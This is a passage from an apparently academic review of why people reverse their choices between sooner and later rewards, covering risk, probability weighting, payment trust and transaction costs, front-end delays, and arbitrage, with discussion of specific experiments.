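The reversal described so far is sensible, so it cannot explain why anyone would use a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts one's own later choices. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that natural selection gives an animal urges that suit the average case, because it can see how much food a bush offers and roughly when it will be ripe, but not the chances of early ripening. When a reward cannot come early, the animal still feels the urge to switch even though switching no longer benefits it, and it is then truly time inconsistent.

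Experiments on pigeons by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green, and by Ainslie, created such a case. A pigeon pecked one key for a small amount of food soon or another for a larger amount later, and could change its choice before the small amount was due. Pecking a third key at the start removed the option to change. Few pigeons used the third key in early rounds. Most of the birds that began using it later had often switched from the large reward to the small one, and many of them then chose the large one. Dasgupta and Maskin interpret the switching as an urge suited to other conditions, which the birds learned to block. But pigeons that discounted hyperbolically and learned from the results might behave the same way. Dasgupta and Maskin recommend a better test, which would examine the choices that a species typically faces and check whether species facing different risks reverse their choices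 differently.

### Do people hold these beliefs?

If risk alone explains the near choice, the person must think the $110 has more than a one in eleven chance of failing to arrive within the week. Under Sozou's exponential distribution, k must then exceed 0.1 per week, so she expects fewer than one in six payments promised a year ahead to arrive. Few participants in a university laboratory can be that pessimistic.

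The long-run figure depends on the distribution Sozou chose. Suppose a participant thinks that one experimenter in ten never pays later and that the other nine always do. Every delayed sum is then worth 90 percent of its face value, however long the delay, which is Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.9 and δ = 1. This belief is far less extreme, and on the first day it produces the same choices as present bias. Once the experimenter has come back in week ten, she no longer has any doubt and chooses to wait. Whether participants distrust experimenters this much is an empirical question.

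In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) asked 31 University of Tokyo students how sure they were of receiving hypothetical payments after delays from a week to 25 years. The stated probability was about 60 percent at one year, and a hyperbola fitted the answers better than an exponential, as Sozou's account requires. Students whose confidence fell faster also tended to discount more steeply (rank correlation 0.47).

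The size of the doubts is harder to reconcile with the account. The median k for stated probability was 0.0014 a day, or about 0.01 a week, so a week's delay would reduce the value of $110 only to about $109. The students also discounted less than even these doubts would warrant. The median k for their money choices was about 0.0005 a day, which values a payment a year away at 85 percent of its amount, well above the probability they gave of receiving it. Of the 26 students for whom the researchers estimated both constants, 16 discounted less steeply than their own stated probabilities imply. They may have ignored the risk because the money was hypothetical, or they may have thought about it only when asked.

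Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences*, also point out that the students always answered the probability questions after choosing and were told to recall their choices, which alone could have produced the correlation. Their own experiment tested the updating step directly by asking 42 Stony Brook students to judge everyday cases, such as how likely an open place on a college course was to stay open for a further period if it had already been open for some weeks. The average answer rose from 0.48 for the shortest history to 0.50 and 0.53 for longer ones. So people do expect what has lasted to go on lasting, but the effect is small, and it is consistent with either a hazard that really falls over time or one that people learn about.

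Luhmann and Bixter then fitted curves to each student's judgments and to a separate set of money choices. Students whose beliefs departed further from a constant hazard also tended to depart further from exponential discounting, with a rank correlation of 0.37. The researchers conclude that beliefs about risk explain non-stationary choice "to a large extent", which is a strong claim for a correlation of that size. The account also predicts that students who saw more risk would discount more, but the experiment found no significant relation between the two. Nor did it test whether anyone kept to a plan after a promise had held for a while.

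Everyone faces the risk of dying, but Halevy (2005) notes that after childhood this risk rises with age, which would make people less patient about distant delays. He suggests that people do not know how frail they are and take each year survived as a sign of robustness. Impatience would then decline with delay if this learning outweighed the effects of ageing. The risk of dying matters little for a wait of one week, because the person is very likely to survive, so the doubt must be about the payment.

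### Inherited caution

In *Evolution and irrationality*, Collins objects that many experiments on time preference involve almost no risk. A possible reply is that people still respond as if there were some because their ancestors lived with it, but he thinks this sounds like a "just-so" story.

Part of the reply is that people may doubt a guarantee. In another experiment, Bixter and Luhmann offered people $16 at once or an 85 percent chance of $44 in 12 days. People chose the $44 more often when they learned of the delay before the risk than when they learned of the risk first. The researchers interpret this to mean that the delay had already made people think of risk, so the stated risk added less. This evidence is indirect, and it bears more on what comes to mind than on how likely people think a loss is.

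Even if the evolutionary account is true, it does not by itself show that the choice is reasonable now. Dasgupta and Maskin defend the urge on the grounds that an animal that cannot observe the chances of early arrival has no better guide than the average over past cases. A person who has read the payment dates on a consent form knows more than that animal, and the average that shaped her urge came from her ancestors' circumstances. A belief about risk should also respond to evidence. If she would wait for the $110 once a bank guaranteed it, she was acting on a belief about risk, which may or may not have been accurate. If she would still take the $100, ancestral risk may explain the urge but gives her no reason to follow it.

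Luhmann and Bixter dispute a standard argument that hyperbolic choice is irrational because an exponential discounter could profit by repeatedly selling the hyperbolic discounter a chance to change her mind. They argue that the hyperbolic discounter is the one who can profit if hazards really do fall with time. If the hazard is constant but unknown, an exponential discounter has an advantage only if she happens to know the true rate. This is a good defence of someone who updates as Sozou describes, because she never buys the change, but it does not help someone who pays to switch when the date arrives despite having no new information.

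People sometimes take steps to keep themselves from acting on the urge. Strotz described savers who put Christmas money into accounts they could not draw on, so that they would not spend it in the summer. Dasgupta and Maskin compare these savers to the pigeons that learned to use the third key. They find it puzzling that evolution did not provide a way to turn off the urge once experience had shown it to be mistaken. They guess that such a mechanism would take a lot of resources to build, and that learning to commit oneself works well enough.

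## Is it immediacy or certainty that people overvalue?

Choices between gambles suggest that the first 1 percent chance of losing a reward lowers its value by far more than the 1 percent assumed in the risk-based explanations so far. Suppose a person chooses between $30 for sure and an 80 percent chance of $40, and then between a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 40 percent chance of $40. The second choice halves both probabilities, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers the $30 option in one pair must prefer it in the other. Many people instead take the sure $30 and then the 40 percent chance of $40. The economist Maurice Allais described choices of this kind in 1953. The extra preference people have for an option because it is certain is called the certainty effect.

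The immediacy effect is the extra preference people have for a reward because it is available at once. Laibson's β represents this effect, and the static reversal in the running example looks like a case of it. But any promise of later payment can fail, so $100 now is also the only certain sum on offer. A person who overvalued certainty but did not care about immediacy could make the same choices.

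### How a small risk can look like present bias

Suppose a promised payment has a 99 percent chance of surviving each week, and the person knows this. If she weighed probabilities at face value, $110 in a week would be worth $108.90 to her and she would wait. Suppose instead that she gives each probability p the weight

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.5)

which is one case of a formula that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998. Certainty keeps a weight of 1, but 99 percent gets only 0.905. The $110 in a week is then worth $99.5, so she takes the $100. For the distant pair, the chances of survival are 0.99^10 and 0.99^11, the weights are 0.728 and 0.717, and the two sums are worth $72.8 and $78.9. She prefers the $110.

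Moving both payments ten weeks later multiplies both chances of survival by 0.904, just as the second pair of gambles multiplied both probabilities by one half. Her reversal over time is therefore the Allais pattern. Probability weighting also explains it with much less risk than the explanations that use unweighted probabilities, which required a chance of default above one in eleven. With these weights, a risk of 0.9 percent a week is enough, though it would have to be about 2.7 percent if the exponent were 0.65 instead of 0.5.

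If both offers survive to week ten, she again faces a certain $100 and a 99 percent chance of $110, and she takes the $100. She knew the risk from the start and has learned nothing about it, whereas someone unsure of the hazard rate would have learned by then that the experimenter is reliable. So she is time invariant and time inconsistent, like a hyperbolic discounter. She could keep to her plan only by continuing to count the risks that the payments have already survived, as Mark Machina has suggested for gambles that unfold in stages. She would then still be comparing $72.8 with $78.9.

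Halevy's model of 2008 generalises the example. Let r be the constant chance per period that a payment fails, δ an ordinary constant discount factor, and g a function that turns probabilities into weights, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The discount function is

D(t) = δ^t · g((1 − r)^t)

If g(p) = p, this is exponential. Impatience is greatest at the present, for every r and t, exactly when

g(pq) > g(p)·g(q)

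for all probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1. The same inequality produces the Allais pattern. Suppose someone is indifferent between x for sure and a chance q of y, so that u(x) = g(q)·u(y). If both probabilities are then multiplied by p, the safer option is worth g(p)·g(q)·u(y) and the riskier one g(pq)·u(y), which is more. Prelec's weights satisfy the inequality because the square root of a sum is smaller than the sum of the square roots.

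In one special case, g(p) equals γp for every probability below 1, where γ is also below 1, and only certain outcomes keep their full weight. The discount function for later periods is then γ·[δ(1 − r)]^t, which is Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic function with γ in place of β. Choices between sums that the experimenter simply promises could not distinguish overvaluing certainty from overvaluing immediacy.

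*Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (Lanier, Miao and colleagues, 2018) groups this model with later work by Thomas Epper and Helga Fehr-Duda (2018) and by Anujit Chakraborty, Halevy and Kota Saito (2020). All three apply rank-dependent utility, a theory in which an outcome's weight depends on its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. According to Reddinger's *Temptation* (2025), the 2020 paper fully characterises how the immediacy effect and the certainty effect are related.

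### Making the immediate reward risky

The two explanations predict different choices when the experimenter adds a stated risk to both options. Suppose a separate draw gives each sum in the near choice only a 50 percent chance of being paid. The draw halves both values for the person with β = 0.9 and no other discounting, so she still prefers the $100. The person with Prelec's weights now waits, because the $100 is no longer certain and is worth $43.5 to her, while the $110 is worth $47.6.

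Keren and Roelofsma (1995), in *Immediacy and Certainty in Intertemporal Choice*, ran this test with hypothetical money. Each of six groups made one choice, between 100 guilders and 110 guilders four weeks later. The 100 guilders were due either immediately or in 26 weeks, and both sums had the same stated chance of being paid.

| Chance of payment | Chose 100 now over 110 in 4 weeks | Chose 100 in 26 weeks over 110 in 30 | Difference |
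|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% | 45 points |
| 90% | 54% | 25% | 29 points |
| 50% | 39% | 33% | 6 points |

When the chance of payment was 50 percent, the immediacy effect had almost disappeared, which a constant β cannot explain. The middle row, where the chance was 90 percent, fits the certainty account less well. If only certainty had extra weight, as in the special case that imitates Laibson's function, a 10 percent risk would have removed the whole difference, but it left 29 of the 45 points. Prelec's weights also fit this row poorly. With the same 1 percent weekly hazard, they make the later 110 guilders worth 10 percent less than an immediate 100 when payment is certain, but about 4 percent more when both sums carry a 10 percent risk. Either some respondents treated 90 percent as practically certain, or immediacy had some effect of its own.

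Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman asked in 2005 whether uncertainty removes the immediacy effect and whether delay removes the certainty effect. Reddinger counts their study, which also used hypothetical money, as confirming Keren and Roelofsma, while Lanier and colleagues say that it largely confirmed the earlier results but "with some nuance". Manel Baucells and Franz Heukamp also found in 2010 that risk weakens present bias, and that delaying gambles can shift choices much as reducing their probabilities does. They used real money, but paid only 3 of their 221 participants, each for one of 17 choices.

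The dissertation *Intertemporal choice under uncertainty* reports that people were more impatient for gambles than for certain outcomes, which is the opposite of what the certainty account predicts. It also reports that people were less averse to risk when outcomes were delayed, which the account does predict, because a delayed outcome is already uncertain.

### Certainty without immediacy

If people overvalue certainty rather than immediacy, they should do so even when no payment is immediate. Andreoni and Sprenger tested this in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2010; journal version 2012), using the convex time budget. Eighty students in San Diego divided 100 tokens between a payment in seven days and another 28 or 56 days after that. The researchers varied the interest rate and the probabilities, p₁ and p₂, that they would send the sooner and later payments. They rolled a die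 at the end of the session to determine whether each payment would be sent.

For someone who maximises discounted expected utility, the usual condition for dividing the tokens becomes

u′(x) = (1 + R) · (p₂/p₁) · D · u′(y)

where R is the interest rate and x, y and D are as before. Only the ratio of the probabilities matters, so two certain payments should lead to the same division as two payments with a 50 percent chance each. In fact 85 percent of the students divided the money differently. When both payments were certain, 81 percent of the divisions put everything on one date, compared with 26 percent when both were risky.

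The researchers also made only one payment certain. When the sooner payment had a 100 percent chance of arriving and the later one had an 80 percent chance, students gave the sooner date 15 percent more of the budget, on average, than when the chances were 50 and 40 percent. When the chances were 80 and 100 percent, the shift toward the later date was about as large, so students favoured the certain payment even when it meant waiting.

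Andreoni and Sprenger conclude that people value certain and uncertain money with different utility functions, and suggest that this preference for certainty may be a source of present bias. They reject Halevy's weighting because it would act like a change in the interest rate, moving tokens in the same direction at every rate. But certainty moved tokens to the sooner date when the interest rate was zero and to the later date when it was high.

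Critics offer a simpler reason for the even divisions. Separate draws settled the two risky payments, so splitting tokens between the dates cut a student's chance of getting nothing from them from 50 percent to 25 percent. Cheung (2013), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, used two designs that removed this opportunity to spread risk. The difference between choices under certainty and under risk fell by just over half when a single draw decided both payments, and it disappeared when 81 students chose from lists that offered one payment or the other. In all 40 comparisons from the lists, the share who took the sooner sum under certainty fell within the 95 percent confidence interval for the risky version.

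Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, a comment with the same title as the original, show that probability weighting can explain the divisions after all if people care about the combined risk of the two payments. Another comment, *Risk preferences may be time preferences*, argues that even discounted expected utility fits the data once analysts stop treating income as consumption. Lanier and colleagues have direct evidence that people want to spread risk over time. More than three quarters of their 103 students came close to maximising a utility function in which spreading risk raises utility, while only 22 percent came close to maximising one in which it makes no difference.

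Cheung's null result does not contradict Keren and Roelofsma. Every sooner payment on his lists was a week away, so his choices were more like the distant pair in their 1995 study, where a 50 percent risk lowered the share choosing the earlier sum only from 37 to 33 percent. Andreoni and Sprenger's students pose a different problem for the certainty account, which assumes that delay itself makes a promise feel uncertain. If the students really gave extra weight to certainty, they gave it to cheques due weeks later. Someone who regards a cheque in five weeks as certain has no reason based on certainty to prefer $100 now to $110 in a week.

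### Work that is certain to count

None of these experiments offered a real reward that was both immediate and certain. Even cash paid on the spot usually depends on the random draw that decides which choice counts. If participants take the draw into account, "$100 now" is a gamble, and this standard payment method may hide the present bias it is meant to measure.

Reddinger tested this with online workers, who had to count the zeros in strings of digits. On a Monday, they divided 360 tasks between that Wednesday and the next, at several exchange rates between the two dates. On the first Wednesday, just before the work began, they divided the tasks again. Reddinger counted a shift of work to the second Wednesday as present bias.

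In the baseline treatment, workers made five choices on each of two days, and one of the ten counted. Other workers knew in advance which exchange rate would count, or learned before choosing on Wednesday which day's choices would count, or both. A worker who had both pieces of information knew when choosing on Wednesday that she would have to do exactly what she chose. The table gives two sets of estimates of β. The pooled estimates use all the data at once. For the two-step estimates, the discount rate and the shape of effort costs come from the baseline group, and β is then estimated for the others.

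| What the worker knew on Wednesday | Chance that her choice counted | β, two-step | β, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither the day nor the rate | 1 in 10 | 0.895 | 1.009 |
| the day | 1 in 5 | 0.775 | 0.921 |
| the rate | 1 in 2 | 0.336 | 0.679 |
| both | certain | 0.281 | 0.581 |

The earlier version of *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2024) relied on the pooled estimates, while the 2025 version prefers the two-step ones on the grounds that pooling gives too much weight to a single exchange rate. Present bias was much stronger under certainty than in the baseline by either method, but its size is much less well established. The two-step estimate of 0.281 has a standard error of 0.19, and only 30 workers in the final sample made a Wednesday choice that they knew would count. The two-step method also takes its discount rate and effort costs from just 30 baseline workers.

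The certainty account can apply to work as well as to money, because a task left until next week might never have to be done, so the certain task today weighs more. But the account predicts that nearly all the present bias will appear as the chance rises from one in two to certainty. With Prelec's weights and a 1 percent weekly risk, something a week away counts for 0.997 of its immediate equivalent when both have one chance in ten of happening, 0.994 at one chance in two, and 0.905 at certainty. In the experiment, most of the present bias had appeared by one chance in two, and Reddinger could not distinguish that group from the one with full certainty (p = 0.73). The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a further jump, but the large present bias that appeared before certainty needs another explanation.

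The effect also looks too big for the risk. Of the 188 workers who finished their Wednesday tasks, 8 failed to complete the following week's session. If everyone had foreseen that 4 percent risk, Prelec's weights would have reduced the weight of next week's work by about 19 percent. The pooled estimate under certainty implies a 42 percent reduction, and the two-step estimate implies a 72 percent reduction.

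An interaction between immediacy and certainty fits better: people are drawn to immediate rewards and put off by immediate effort, but less so when the reward or effort is uncertain. That would explain why β was already low at one chance in two, and why some of the immediacy effect remained at a 10 percent risk in 1995. It would not explain why so little of the effect remained at a 50 percent risk.

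The workers may also have paid more attention to choices that were likely to count. Reddinger's screens displayed the odds beside the choices, and a worker who sees that her answer has a 10 percent chance of mattering has little reason to reconsider what she chose on Monday. Andreoni and Sprenger told their students to treat each decision as if it would determine their payments, which may be why the students responded to stated certainty even though each of their 84 choices was unlikely to be drawn. Knowing the exchange rate may also have mattered in itself, because the rate affects the total amount of work.

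A small risk would separate these explanations better than a large one. An experimenter could have each person make a single choice about real work or food, and compare choices that are certain to count with choices that have a 95 percent chance of counting. That five-point difference should not change attention or the pull of the moment much. But under Prelec's weights, the delayed option in the running example would rise from 99.5 percent of the immediate option's value to 107.7 percent, and most of the apparent present bias would disappear.

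## Payment trust, transaction costs and front-end delay

An experimenter who offers $100 now or $110 in a week usually hands over the $100 in the room. To get the $110, the participant may have to make a second trip, deposit a cheque or remind a professor who has forgotten to pay. Suppose the person in the running example would give $12 to avoid this trouble and does not mind the wait itself. In the near choice, the $110 is worth $98 to her, so she takes the $100. In the distant choice, both sums involve the trouble, so they are worth $88 and $98, and she picks the larger. Any amount above $10 would produce the same two choices.

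The cost also produces a dynamic reversal. If the experimenter comes back in week ten with cash, the $100 again takes no trouble to collect and the $110 is worth $98, so she abandons her plan to wait. A hyperbolic discounter would do the same, but this person has no preference for the present. She also gains $2 by changing her mind. On the first day she assumed she would have to collect the $100 in week ten. Had she known someone would bring it, she would have chosen it from the start.

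Distrust works in a similar way, but its effect in week ten depends on what she doubts. If she thinks that one experimenter in ten never pays later, she will wait in week ten, because the return visit removes her doubt. If she instead trusts the experimenter but thinks that one cheque in ten gets lost in the post, she makes the same two choices on the first day but takes the cash in week ten, because the cheque for $110 is still as risky as it was.

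Larger sums can separate the effect of a fixed transaction cost from that of doubt about payment. Suppose a person can have $1,000 now or $1,100 in a week. If her only concern is a nuisance that costs her $12, she waits. If she instead sees a one-in-ten chance that the later payment won't arrive, that risk lowers its expected value by $110 to $990, and she takes the $1,000.

### A fixed cost of delay

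Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2009), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, used this difference to find out what form present bias takes. They asked 27 New York University students how much money today would be worth the same to them as sums of $10 to $100 due in three days to six months. In a second session, they asked how large a later sum would match a given sum today. They then modelled the present value of y dollars at delay t as

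α·y·d(t) − b

where d(t) is a smooth discount function, α plays the part of Laibson's β, and b is a fixed cost of any delay, in dollars. In the answers from the second session, b averaged about $4. The estimate of α was above 1 for 16 of the students and never below 0.92, so the apparent present bias came mostly from the fixed cost. Once the model included b, the data could not show for several students whether d(t) was exponential or hyperbolic.

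A $4 cost on later payments explains reversals over small sums, because it reduces $12 tomorrow to $8, which is less than $10 today. It cannot explain a preference for $100 now over $110 later. The $4 estimate is also rough. Seven students gave the largest allowed answer to all 30 questions, and they are probably the seven whose estimated costs are nearly identical, at about $5.40. Without them, the average is about $3.30. Benhabib and colleagues sent later payments to campus mailboxes to spare students a trip, and they regard the remaining cost as psychological. But they made immediate payments on the spot, so the estimated cost may include the trouble of watching for a cheque and cashing it later.

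### Making the two payments alike

The usual remedy is a front-end delay, in which the earlier payment is delayed too. For example, the experimenter offers $100 in one week or $110 in two weeks. Participants then face the same trouble collecting either payment and the same doubt about whether it will arrive, so these factors cannot favour the $100.

Coller and Williams (1999), in *Eliciting Individual Discount Rates*, suspected that factors other than discount rates caused several known anomalies. They gave participants a notarised promise of payment from a permanent faculty member, and gave some of them a front-end delay. The average discount rate was 71 percent a year without the delay and just over 30 percentage points lower with it, according to Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011) in *Discounting Behavior*. Andersen and colleagues note that the original analysis left the statistical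 significance of the drop unclear, partly because it omitted 22 of the 199 participants. They reanalysed the full data and found a clear effect. Benhabib and colleagues give lower rates for the same experiment, 28 to 41 percent without the delay and 22 to 28 percent with it. They also point out that present bias would cause such a drop, because a front-end delay removes that bias from the comparison.

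Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Melonie Williams (2002) used the method with a sample of Danish adults. Every choice had a front-end delay, and the average discount rate was 28.1 percent. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) again delayed the earlier payment, but they also used choices between gambles to estimate how much less people value extra money as they receive more of it. Correcting for this lowered the estimated discount rate from 25.2 to 10.1 percent. Andersen and colleagues report that their main results hold when they allow for hyperbolic discounting. Because both Danish studies delayed the earlier payment, neither could detect a β that applies only to money available immediately.

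The next Danish experiment could compare choices with and without a front-end delay. *Discounting Behavior*, published in 2014, reports choices that 413 adults made in 2009. About half had no front-end delay, and the others had a 30-day delay. The earlier sum was 1,500 or 3,000 kroner (roughly $300 or $600), and the other sum came two weeks to a year later. Participants received any money due that day at the end of the session. For later payments, they got a written guarantee from Copenhagen Business School, which they could post to a bank to arrange the transfer.

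Later payment was therefore slightly more trouble for half the participants, yet Andersen and colleagues found a β indistinguishable from 1. The estimated discount rate was 5.6 percent a year. Present bias should have made the rate lower for people with the front-end delay, but their rate was 1.7 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Estimated rates did fall with delay over the shortest horizons, but these estimates were too imprecise to provide much evidence.

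The Danish data showed no fixed cost either, although $4 is only about 1 percent of the smaller principal. In a separate paper, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011) found that Danes discounted smaller sums slightly more steeply, but not when the analysis included choices between two delayed sums. That fits a fixed cost, which would reduce both delayed sums equally and so cancel out.

Researchers can also equalise trust and transaction costs across payments without delaying the earlier one. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, tried this with 97 undergraduates in San Diego. In each of 45 choices, students divided tokens between two payment dates, the earlier of which was the same day, a week later or five weeks later. All payments, including same-day ones, arrived as cheques in locked campus mailboxes that the students already used. The students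 addressed the envelopes themselves and wrote the amounts and dates inside the flaps. They also got Andreoni's business card and his promise to deliver any missing payment by hand. In a survey, 97 percent said they trusted the payments to arrive.

Each student also received a $10 participation fee, half on the earlier date and half on the later. If the person with the $12 nuisance cost were to receive $5 now and $5 next week whatever she chose, she would have to deal with next week's payment anyway. The nuisance would no longer count against the $110, so she would wait.

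Andreoni and Sprenger found average annual discount rates of 25 to 35 percent and, to their surprise, no present bias. They suggest that differences in risk or transaction costs produced some of what earlier researchers had called present bias. They also suggest that money may be the wrong thing to study, because models of temptation concern consumption.

### What a front-end delay also removes

A front-end delay is a poor test of why people favour the $100 in the near choice, because it removes the immediacy along with the transaction costs and the doubt about payment. The table shows how four people value the two sums, with the $100 listed first. None of them discounts for any other reason. In the third column, both sums come by the same method, such as a transfer to a phone, and the $100 arrives at once.

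| Reason for taking the $100 | $100 in hand, $110 in a week | Front-end delay | Same method, first sum at once | In week ten, $100 in hand again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 of trouble unless someone hands over the money | 100 or 98 | 88 or 98 | 88 or 98 | 100 or 98 |
| one payment in ten goes astray | 100 or 99 | 90 or 99 | 90 or 99 | 100 or 99 |
| one experimenter in ten never pays later | 100 or 99 | 90 or 99 | 100 or 99 | 100 or 110 |
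| present bias, β = 0.9 | 100 or 99 | 90 or 99 | 100 or 99 | 100 or 99 |

With a front-end delay, all four people wait. If both payments are made by the same method and the first is immediate, inconvenience and lost payments no longer affect the choice, but present bias and distrust of the experimenter still do. The researcher therefore has to rule out distrust in some other way.

Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, ran this kind of experiment in Nairobi. The 494 participants, adults from two informal settlements, made 48 choices, each dividing 400 or 600 shillings (about $4 or $6) between two dates. Median daily spending was about $1.50. All payments came through M-Pesa, a mobile-money service the participants already used, and could be exchanged for cash at a shop across the street. Everyone had received M-Pesa transfers from the laboratory before. As in San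 Diego, half the participation fee was paid on each date.

The researchers varied only the time of day the money arrived. In the immediate treatment, same-day payments usually reached people's phones before they left the building. In the end-of-day treatment, same-day payments arrived by six in the evening, at least four hours after the morning session. In each treatment, payments on later dates arrived at the corresponding time of day.

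| Treatment | Share put on the earlier date when it was today | Share when it was two or four weeks away | Estimates of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 47.7% | 44.9% | 0.902 to 0.924 |
| End of day | 43.6% | 42.9% | 0.982 to 0.992 |

The difference in β between the treatments was statistically significant (p between 0.014 and 0.025). Estimates for individuals show a smaller gap, with a median β of 0.938 for immediate payment and 0.978 for end-of-day payment. The end-of-day estimates are imprecise enough to allow a β of about 0.95, so an afternoon's wait weakened present bias but may not have eliminated it. The immediate sessions ran in 2015 and 2016 but the end-of-day sessions ran only in 2016, so a change in who took part could account for some of the gap.

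Distrust of the laboratory could produce the same pattern, because participants could check an immediate payment before leaving but not one due that evening. However, 98 percent said they expected both payments to arrive on time. Even if the other 2 percent expected no later payment, that would lower the average value of a promised payment by only 2 percent, compared with the 8 to 10 percent in the estimates. But it was a yes-or-no question, and someone who was 90 percent sure would probably have answered yes. The laboratory had paid the participants before, which is better evidence that such doubts were small.

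A temporary shortage of cash is another possible cause. Balakrishnan and colleagues asked 324 of the participants how much cash they expected to have on each payment date. Those who expected to have less on the later date did not shift money towards it, and controlling for these expectations did not change the result. Having savings in the bank was also not related to a person's β.

### Reading the earlier null results

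The Kenyan result suggests that Andreoni and Sprenger may have found no present bias because their earliest payments did not feel immediate. Staffed mail centres allowed them to put cheques straight into the locked boxes, according to the 2010 version of their paper, but students still had to fetch and cash the cheques. Balakrishnan and colleagues count five convex-budget experiments on money, including Andreoni and Sprenger's, in which the first payment was or could have been slightly delayed. Only one of the five found present bias, and only in people who had not yet reached payday. Of the three experiments with immediate payment, two found substantial present bias and the third found weaker signs of it.

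The Danish experiment of 2009 doesn't fit this explanation, because half its participants could be paid at the end of the session. Each choice had only a 1 in 400 chance of counting, and Reddinger's online workers showed less present bias when their choices were unlikely to count. But the chance in Nairobi was also low, at 1 in 72. The Danes were far richer and were choosing between much larger sums, so an hour or a day may have made less difference to what they could buy.

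A null result with a front-end delay is still evidence about the shape of discounting after the delay. A person with the hyperbolic function and k = 0.2 per week values $100 in one week at $83.3 and $110 in two weeks at $78.6. She therefore takes the $100, although she would wait for the $110 if the choice were between ten and eleven weeks. If people show no such reversal behind a front-end delay, that counts against a discount rate that keeps falling this steeply, but it does not test for a β that applies only to money available at once.

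Without a front-end delay, a reversal shows only that people value money in hand more than a constant discount rate would imply. When the later payment is also more trouble to collect or less certain to arrive, as in many early experiments, the reversal is not evidence of a preference for the present. The Nairobi experiment supports a stronger conclusion because it made both payments equally easy to collect and gave people good reason to trust the laboratory. It suggests that immediacy itself matters, with a β of about 0.9 for people who live on very little. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not ask participants to choose again when the later dates arrived, so we don't know whether they would have abandoned a patient plan.

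## Why choices over money may not show preferences over consumption

The participants in Nairobi didn't have to spend a payment on the day it arrived. Someone who takes $100 today may keep it until next month, and someone who waits for $110 may spend part of it beforehand with a credit card. Economists call money fungible because one dollar can stand in for another, including a dollar from a different date. If people take full advantage of this, they will choose between payments based on the interest rates they face, and their choices won't show how strongly they prefer to consume now.

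The argument has three premises:

- The person cares about what she consumes, and she need not consume a payment on the day she receives it.
- She can borrow and save outside the experiment.
- She considers the experimenter's offer together with the rest of her finances.

Suppose a participant can both borrow and save at 5 percent a year. She can turn $100 today into $105 in a year, or the reverse, so she should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate and spend the money whenever she likes. Patient and impatient people will then make the same choice. Profiting from a gap between the experimenter's rate and the market's is called arbitrage.

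### Borrowing at 20 percent and saving at 3

In practice, people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. Suppose a participant borrows at 20 percent a year and saves at 3 percent, and the experimenter offers her $100 today or a larger sum in a year. She should refuse any later sum below $103, because she could take the $100 and save it. She should accept any later sum above $120, even if she wants to spend money today, because she could borrow $100 now, repay $120 from the later payment and keep the rest.

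Between these limits, the choice can depend on when a person wants to spend the money. If the later sum is $110, someone who wants to spend everything today will take the $100, because borrowing against the $110 would give her only $91.67. Someone who wants to spend everything in a year will wait, because the $100 would grow only to $103. Coller and Williams therefore treated a switching point between the two market rates as a person's true discount rate. If the switching point fell outside them, they concluded only that her rate lay beyond the limit.

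Cubitt and Read (2007), in *Can intertemporal choice experiments elicit time preferences for consumption?*, argue that this is still too optimistic. Suppose she doesn't discount, but wants to spread the money evenly over the two dates. With the $100, she can spend $50 today and have $51.50 in a year. With the $110, she can borrow $50 to spend today, but after repaying $60 she has only $50 left. She takes the $100, and the experimenter infers a discount rate above 10 percent when her true rate is zero. A reply, *Can Intertemporal Choice Experiments Elicit Time Preferences for Consumption? Yes*, reports a direct test in which the preferences that would mislead an experimenter turned out to be implausible.

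The error is small if the payments are small compared with her other spending, because she then gains little by spreading them. But *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (Dean and Sautmann, 2020) illustrates another problem with small payments, using an example of two people. Each earns 3 units in each of two periods, can borrow and save at zero interest, and gets enjoyment log(c) from consuming c. The patient one has δ = 1 and consumes 3 in each period. The impatient one has δ = 1/2, so she borrows and consumes 4 and then 2. An extra unit is then worth 1/4 to her in the first period and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in the second. Both people will therefore wait for any positive interest the experimenter offers. The second person's impatience determines how much she borrows, but it does not show in her choices between small payments.

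This holds even if she consumes each payment on the day it arrives, as long as she has arranged her other spending as she wants it and keeps that spending in mind when she judges the offer.

The argument cannot explain the reversal in the running example. At 20 percent a year, borrowing $100 for a week costs about 35 cents, so she should take the $110 in both the near and distant choices. She would have a financial reason to take the $100 only if her cheapest loan cost more than 10 percent a week, or over 14,000 percent a year. The argument casts more doubt on experiments that found no present bias over money, because participants who feel a strong pull towards the present might still choose by market rates.

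### Do people arbitrage?

There is good evidence that people don't spend payments at once. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ernesto Reuben, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales in which participants could have a cheque immediately or a larger one two weeks later. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque waited over two weeks to cash it. They may have spent other money in the meantime, knowing they had the cheque, but an arbitrageur would not have given up the larger sum for a cheque she didn't cash until after the larger one was available.

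Measured discount rates are also too high for arbitrage to explain. In an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, choices over money showed almost no present bias, with β at 0.98, but implied a discount rate of 87 percent a year. Market rates can't account for that unless the participants had very poor access to credit. Coller and Williams explained the arbitrage argument to some of their participants, but their answers still varied more than borrowing and saving rates could explain, so ignorance of the argument is not the whole explanation either.

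The alternative is narrow bracketing, which means judging an offer without considering one's other money. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, tested for it by making arbitrage as easy as they could. They recruited 128 students in San Diego who had savings accounts at the same bank and moved all the money by instant transfer. Each student divided up to $21 between today and four weeks from now, and between four and eight weeks from now, at four-week interest rates from zero to 28.5 percent.

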